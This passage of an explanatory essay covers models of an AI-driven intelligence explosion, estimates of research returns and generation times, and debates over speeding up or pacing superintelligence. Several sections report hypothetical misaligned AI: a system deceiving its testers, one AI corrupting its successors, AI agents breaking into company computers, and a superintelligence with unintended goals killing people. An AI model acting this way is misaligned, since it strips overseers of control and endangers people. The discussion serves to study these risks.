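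Papers on this subject often report a number called r, which has two meanings. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the last. Other researchers use it for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.6 and 0.8 in those cases. When one is above 1, so is the other, so either shows whether growth accelerates. But a reader who mistakes a ratio of 1.6 for an exponent of 1.6 would expect A to become infinite after 2.4 years instead of 4.8.

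Ord points out that this is a model of a *labour* explosion. The artificial researchers become cheaper to run and more numerous, but none becomes more intelligent. He thinks the model may give a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

He also shows that, because the model uses a fixed power of A, it leaves out the possibility that the total grows faster than exponentially for ever without becoming infinite at any date. This would happen if each artificial researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of such researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other.

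### How much harder ideas become to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the United States, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60%, but crop yields grew 15% more slowly.

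Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip has risen eighteenfold. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but growth can still accelerate if λ is larger than β.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the ratio λ/β from history. If a technology and the research effort behind it have both grown steadily, the ratio is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of the effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so the ratio is roughly five. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured would not have prevented an explosion in the number of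 transistors.

As Thorstad says, though, transistors are not intelligence. The ratio needs to be estimated separately for each field. Drug research, for example, would give a much lower ratio, because spending rose steeply while the number of new drugs each year did not.

For AI software, estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures for how fast algorithms improve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, and Anson Ho and colleagues estimate threefold. A newer estimate by Ho, covering all stages of training, is tenfold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. If total research effort has tripled each year, the three estimates give ratios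 of about 0.8, 1.0 and 2.1.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used earlier estimates for several kinds of software to argue that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Parker Whitfill later found central estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. From such estimates, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They note that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

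### Whether computers would hold the researchers back

An AI system doing research usually has to test its ideas, which takes computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that in 2024, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and other training that the public never saw, and 10% for the final training of its models. AI companies have been adding both researchers and chips, so it is hard to say how much each has contributed to their progress.

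Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, so that total research effort is the square root of L × E, where E is the amount of experimental computing. If λ is 0.8 for total effort, doubling both researchers and computing multiplies output by 1.74. Doubling only the researchers multiplies effort by 1.41 and output by 1.32, so the exponent on labour alone is 0.4. This is the difference between the two cases in the table. With β = 0.5, the same field could speed up if experiments kept pace with researchers and slow down if they did not.

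Better software might solve this problem by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If the software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many small models on the same chips. But this helps only if results from small models are informative about large ones. If an idea has to be tested on a model nearly as large as the largest the company can train, the number of useful experiments stays about the same even as the software improves.

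In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether researchers and computing can replace each other, using data on researchers, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that if the two are easily interchangeable, companies should use more computing when it becomes cheaper relative to staff. In their basic model, the two were good substitutes. When they allowed for experiments that have to grow with the largest models, the same data suggested that a company needs both, and that more researchers would achieve little without more computing.

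Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to decide between these models. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models by extrapolating from very small ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. The claim that experiments must keep growing seems the most likely of all the objections to a fast explosion to be right, and experiments inside AI companies could settle much of the question.

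Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Models can avoid this limit on tasks where software can check their answers. This includes some AI research, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster.

AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by only about half. Some programs also have little room to improve, because one that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until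 AI gets better at the parts that are still slow.

### How long each round takes

The equation for A treats improvement as continuous, as if a system could use each tiny gain immediately. In practice, developers have to finish an improved system before it can help them with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He shows that *singular* growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

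The speed explosion, which Ord traces to Solomonoff's work in 1985, is a simple example. Speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months and so on, and these periods add up to four years. But if no round could take less than six months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips, every later doubling would also take six months.

| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum time | Speed with a six-month minimum |
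|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 5 | – | 64 |
| 6 | – | 256 |

With the minimum, the machines are 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed then quadruples every year. This growth is exponential rather than singular, but the two are indistinguishable for the first three and a half years.

Ord proves that growth is singular if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Larger gains can't make up for generation times that stay too long. If every generation took six months and made a machine a million times better, the machine would still be only finitely capable on any given date. But if each generation took half as long as the last, a machine that gained one unit per generation would become infinitely capable in a finite time. For the same reason, a falling *doubling*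 time doesn't show that growth is singular, because doubling times can fall when gains get bigger, even if generation times don't change.

Each cycle of AI improvement seems almost certain to take some minimum time. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself doesn't change. Improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. A large training run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time either would save.

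Even if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth could be fast, because it also depends on the gain in each round. If every six-month round brought a tenfold improvement, capability would grow a hundredfold a year. Ord thinks a plausible path would begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerate while AI took over the work, and then settle into much faster exponential growth before levelling off. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, ten years of progress would take one year.

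His result also limits what anyone can learn from early data. A growth rate that rises steadily, from 10% in one month to 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, never produces a singularity, though many people would conclude that one was coming. An explosion could also begin with disappointing returns that improved later. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence, but he would also want to know how fast the generation time is falling and how much further it could fall.

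### What AI already does in AI research

The companies' own figures show that AI does far more of their research than it did a year ago. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led, so the second figure depends on how accurate those ratings are.

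Neither figure measures how much faster the research is going. If AI took over work that fills 26% of the staff's time and had no other effect, the same work would take the staff 74% as long, so they could get through it about 35% faster (1/0.74). The true gain could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to check what the AI has done.

OpenAI said in September that its systems, under human direction, could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This is also the company's own assessment, and its agents fail most of its two-to-four-hour tasks when they work alone. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 Astra cannot do some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

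Tests of narrower abilities provide some evidence. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and others that were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. An automated system also produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could do the engineering but abandoned good ideas too early. The workshop paper does not show that this problem has been solved.

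Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, because about a year is a short time to show that a change is sustained.

Ramez Naam argues that an intelligence explosion should be visible outside AI companies. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at the same pace as before while AI went from writing hardly any of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

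The steady trend is good evidence that an explosion had not begun by September 2026, but weaker evidence that AI contributes little. In Jones's model, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing, so AI may have helped maintain a pace that human researchers alone could not have kept up.

### The loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the industry is to what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities:

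- the return to research, which is the ratio λ/β;
- the percentage increase in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage increase in AI capability when software efficiency rises by 1%.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. In the simple model, where AI does all the research, the last two quantities multiply to 1, so only λ/β matters. While people still do much of the work, a 1% improvement in software adds less than 1% to total research effort. If λ/β is 1.6, that improvement would have to add more than 0.625% to research effort for progress to accelerate by itself.

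Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity for each additional point on Epoch AI's index. They roughly estimate that the actual rise has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. A ten-point gain would multiply research productivity by about 2.4 at the estimated rate, compared with four at the threshold. They conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback was getting stronger and might soon pass the threshold.

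On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If outside help improves software by 1%, the better software leads to a further improvement of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. As long as companies kept adding people and chips at a steady rate, this feedback would still eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast as it would be without it. Progress would then stay at that pace instead of accelerating further.

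The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's 2025 trial. If the true figure were 4.5%, the feedback would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.4. The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the disputed ratio λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues need data on how much computing AI companies use to run artificial researchers to estimate the threshold properly, but they could find none that was public.

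Their calculation also leaves out the loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Their wider model adds the strength of such loops to that of the research loop, so AI progress could keep accelerating itself even if the research loop alone stayed below the threshold. This would happen more slowly, because companies have to build data centres and factories.

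*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* expresses more alarm, although it relies on much of the same evidence. Chan's co-authors include Eth and Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (two founders of modern neural networks), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity. The paper cites Cunningham and colleagues for its claim that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it, so the two papers are not independent evidence on this point.

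Chan and colleagues argue that full automation would bring the largest change. They calculate that once AI can match top researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them with the computing power it already has. The leading companies now employ only thousands. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues say that most AI research, and possibly all of it, is on track to be automated within a few years.

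The estimate of millions explains why people who know about these bottlenecks still take an explosion seriously. If λ is 0.4, a workforce a thousand times as large would do research about 16 times as fast, at least until the easier discoveries ran out. But the calculation assumes that AI can do the whole job, including choosing which ideas to pursue. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that agents are now useful in many parts of AI development, but that it is still unclear how well self-improving agents can make frontier research more efficient.

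AI might also fail to match many human abilities even after an explosion in software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become superhuman at making training more efficient, and at much of programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at work where good data are scarce or results are hard to check. Whether the gains would spread to plumbing, diplomacy or drug trials depends on the extent to which cheaper and better software can replace experience in those fields.

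## Whether machine capability should be sped up

As a young man, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring about the singularity sooner, and in 2001 he called reaching it as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life", as Thorstad recalls. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. He still expected machines to far surpass humans, but had changed his mind about what they would do to us afterwards.

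Whether anyone should speed up machine capability depends partly on whether machines will outpace people, but also on what the machines would be good for, how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, and whose gains and losses count.

### What a delay would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If much more capable machines could prevent many of these deaths, more people will die needlessly each year without them. The investor Marc Andreessen argued fiercely in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing a life-saving AI from existing is "a form of murder". He also expects cheap intelligence and cheap energy to make physical goods as cheap as pencils, which would matter most to the poor. Heads of AI companies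 have since made similar promises. In 2024 Sam Altman wrote of fixing the climate and discovering all of physics, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade.

If delaying AI by a year postpones all of its effects by a year, the delay leads to as many deaths as AI would eventually prevent in a year. About 62 million people die annually, so if AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, 31 million more people would die because of the delay. Even a tenth of that would be terrible. But it would be wrong to call the delay murder. Regulators who make a company test a new drug for a year also let people die whom the drug would have saved, and most of us accept this because some untested drugs kill.

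### What superintelligence would add

The benefits of faster AI are a reason to hurry towards superintelligence only if lesser systems could not provide them. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book, gives reasons to doubt that superintelligence would solve problems like poverty and climate change. These are partly coordination problems, in which many people acting in their own short-term interest would have to behave differently. A solution would also have to be morally acceptable and arrive in time. Tuberculosis, for example, kills more than a million people a year even though drugs that cure it have existed for decades. A more intelligent machine might design better drugs, but lack of knowledge is not the main reason people still die of the disease.

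Ageing is a better case for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to stop it. But narrower systems can help even here, as AlphaFold does, though it only predicts the shapes of proteins. Someone who wants faster cures could therefore push for better medical AI without wanting faster progress in general AI.

The draft concludes that the hoped-for benefits don't justify large risks, such as worsening climate change by building data centres that use a lot of power. It argues that a machine limited enough to be useful soon might lack the abilities our hardest problems require. That is possible, but it is a weak reason to expect little benefit. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that a machine with obvious weaknesses can still find answers that people had sought for generations. The draft's point about coordination is stronger, because a climate plan, unlike a correct proof, still needs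 governments to carry it out.

### The rival who would not stop

Many people who worry about AI still build it because they think someone worse will if they don't. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists this among the main reasons the AI race continues. If Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would carry on, and if the United States slowed down, China would not.

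A made-up example shows how the argument works. Two companies each value surviving at 100 points and being first at another 20. The chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10% if both go slowly, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. A company that races alone comes first, and otherwise each has an even chance of doing so. The table gives the average result for one company.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
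|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 99 | 85 |
| Company races | 102 | 88 |

Each company gains three points by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 88, although both would have got 99 if they had both gone slowly. So the argument is a good reason not to slow down *alone*, and an equally good reason to seek an agreement.

Whether a company should race also depends on how much winning is worth. If being first were worth only 5 points, each company would do better to go slowly even if the other raced. Anyone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the AI would kill everyone no matter who built it would have no reason to race.

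### Losing control

Engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers therefore can't choose a system's goals precisely, and that it will probably end up pursuing things nobody intended. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people and would benefit greatly from the energy and materials that keep them alive. Engineers usually make technology safe by failing and trying again, but they couldn't do that here because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

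Andreessen has called this kind of fear a category error because AI is not alive and wants nothing, but a chess program can beat people without wanting anything in that sense. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object more convincingly that the theory is speculative and that nobody has shown that any existing design can improve itself autonomously. This is a reason to doubt that doom is nearly certain. Training might, for instance, produce goals close enough to ours. But the objection doesn't make the danger negligible, and a 10% chance that everyone dies would be reason enough for great caution.

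The speed of progress matters separately from the level machines reach. Ord warns that self-improving AI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than efforts to reduce them, because safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's responses would not accelerate as much. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of failure that people can study and respond to. If the models involved had been far more capable, the first warning might have come too late. Ord adds that one badly behaved AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

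People could also lose something important even without a catastrophe. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane fear that people will gradually give up thinking critically as they consult a machine before forming their own judgement. Others worry that people will lose their sense of purpose. Comparative advantage might leave a teacher with a job, but it may be hard to take pride in lessons that a machine could give much better. Bostrom argued in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that life could stay meaningful even if nobody needed to work, but the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that most readers will find Bostrom's scenarios repellent. These worries are mainly about where AI is heading, but speed makes them worse because people need time to find out which decisions they want to keep for themselves.

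### Whose lives count

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should minimise the risk of extinction and hardly worry about delay. He estimates that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

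His 2026 paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Building superintelligence, he says, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching with a risk x of killing everyone gives a longer average life when

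(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but that limit depends mostly on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In reality people can also wait, and a simpler calculation shows when waiting is better. Suppose that success benefits only those alive to see it, that 0.8% of people die each year, and that the current risk of catastrophe is 20%. Launching now gives each person an 80% chance of benefiting. After a year's delay, each person has a 99.2% chance of still being alive, so their chance of benefiting is 0.992 × (1 − p), where p is the new risk of catastrophe. This equals 80% when p is about 19.35%, so waiting a year improves each person's chance if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points.

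| Delay | Share still alive | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.2% | 19.4% |
| 5 years | 96.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 years | 92.3% | 13.3% |
| 20 years | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| 28 years | 79.9% | impossible |

After 28 years, more than a fifth of the people now alive would have died waiting, so even removing the risk entirely would not make up for the delay. The rows for longer delays understate these deaths, because people's death rate will rise as they age. But someone who counts a billion years of future lives would find a year's delay worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

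Besides future generations, the calculation leaves out the ordinary years of life that a catastrophe would take from people, which matter little beside 1,400 years but a lot beside a modest benefit. It also leaves out illness during the wait and other dangers that AI might have reduced. And it doesn't show whether anyone would use the extra year to make AI safer.

Bostrom's own timing model includes the ordinary years and uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 years left. The best time to wait is

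t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is today's risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. The table applies the formula to a few cases, counting distant years of life as much as near ones.

| Risk today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | by 10% a year | by half each year | by 90% a year |
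|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety work is very fast and often pointless when it is very slow. In one case in the third row, the optimal wait is zero despite a 50% risk of killing everyone, which is a good reason to look closely at how outcomes are valued in the model.

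Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. He objects that it leaves out future people, whom Bostrom's earlier work put first, and that most people would refuse to gamble everyone's life for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom never discusses. Bostrom could reply that nobody asked dying people to consent to a delay, but that would be a reason to ask everyone rather than let a few companies decide.

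Average life expectancy is also a strange thing to maximise. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can equally represent the share of humanity expected to die. Under his first model, killing nine people in ten would then be worthwhile if each survivor gained 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, even if a lottery chose the survivors.

The two papers don't contradict each other, and the 2003 one already argued that a person-affecting view gives more weight to speed. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that an overall verdict would also depend on other important factors, and says that his planned analysis of extinction risk "might never get done". One defence in the paper's discussion is that the person-affecting view may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" even if it shouldn't decide alone. That seems right, but a parliament that gave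 future generations even a few votes would accept much longer delays than his tables suggest.

Existing people have conflicting interests too. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept more. Binder also concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because a selfish developer may respond to a safer system by launching it sooner.

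### Protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing those that endanger them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended something similar in a 2023 reply to Andreessen's manifesto. For example, better air filters and faster vaccine development would make engineered diseases less dangerous, and software without security holes would make it harder for a rogue AI to break into computer systems.

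Speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones would give people many of the benefits early, but some technologies can be used for both protection and harm. For example, an AI that finds security holes helps people who want to repair them as well as people who want to exploit them. Developers can still favour defenders, for instance by giving them access first.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Safety researchers now have to guess what the first AGI will be like. Once they have the real system, they can probe it and even use it to help with their research, so he expects them to make very rapid progress for a while. He would base the length of the pause on test results, launching quickly if they are good and waiting longer if they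 are bad.

Bostrom is probably right that a month of testing the actual system would be more useful than a month of theory. But the plan assumes that the system stays contained while people examine it. If it can deceive its testers, or start improving itself quickly, the pause may begin too late. The case for hurrying would also weaken if cures for ageing were coming even without advanced AI. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would at today's rate of decline.

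### Pacing by agreement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. One supporter added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

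In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) noted that no formal agreement to slow down existed, although the White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release. Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test them. In September, Amodei called for progress slow enough for safety to keep up, and Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and his government and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

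Amodei and Altman went further on 30 November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment with human values. Because voluntary steps don't bind everyone, he now wants laws that require risk assessments before each new training run, testing, and independent experts working inside AI companies. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

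Amodei also proposes limiting how soon each new AI model can help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and that he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would limit this cycle to at most four rounds a year. Ord's result about generation times implies that this would rule out growth towards infinity at a finite date, but each round could still bring large gains.

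Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Amodei's rule would limit how fast machines improve. A limit on ability seems harder to enforce than a waiting period, because regulators would need an agreed measure of how far a machine is ahead of people. For a waiting period, they would need to track dates and decide which models it covers.

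Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race may simply be a poor sales pitch. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that Amodei's rules would let established companies keep out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by racing to set an example it pushes others to race too.

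Mixed motives don't make a rule bad, especially one that would bind the company proposing it. The objection about competition is harder to answer. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Bostrom finds such pauses relatively attractive because they end by themselves when a rival catches up, but this also means they can't last long.

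Government bans and treaties could last longer but could also go wrong in more ways. Bostrom warns that work might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, and that an exemption for national security might shift it to the military. Chips and better algorithms could pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept a needed one later, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These risks are reasons to design an agreement carefully, with data-centre inspections and a fixed end date. Despite his warnings, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might manage a short pause.

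### If no explosion is coming

Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion weaken both the case for hurrying and the case for a ban. If machines won't soon become vastly more intelligent than people, a year's delay is less likely to deprive anyone of a 1,400-year life. He suggests concentrating on problems with better evidence, such as biased decisions, systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and the effects of AI on jobs and wages. He would still support *windfall clauses*, in which companies promise to share profits above some very high level, but considers them less urgent. He also notes that the singularity hypothesis helped shift charitable money away from global health, so mistaken fears lead to deaths too.

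Thorstad adds that if dangerous systems are a long way off, it may be better to leave some of the safety work to later generations, who will know more and have more money. Safety techniques for today's models might be useless for whatever replaces them, just as techniques for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would help little now.

That reason to wait was more persuasive when Thorstad published it in 2024 than it is in late 2026. AI agents have since broken into a real company's computers, and the need to prevent this doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. A sceptic could therefore add the security of existing systems to Thorstad's list and support compulsory testing and outside inspectors, while seeing no need for a speed limit on self-improvement.
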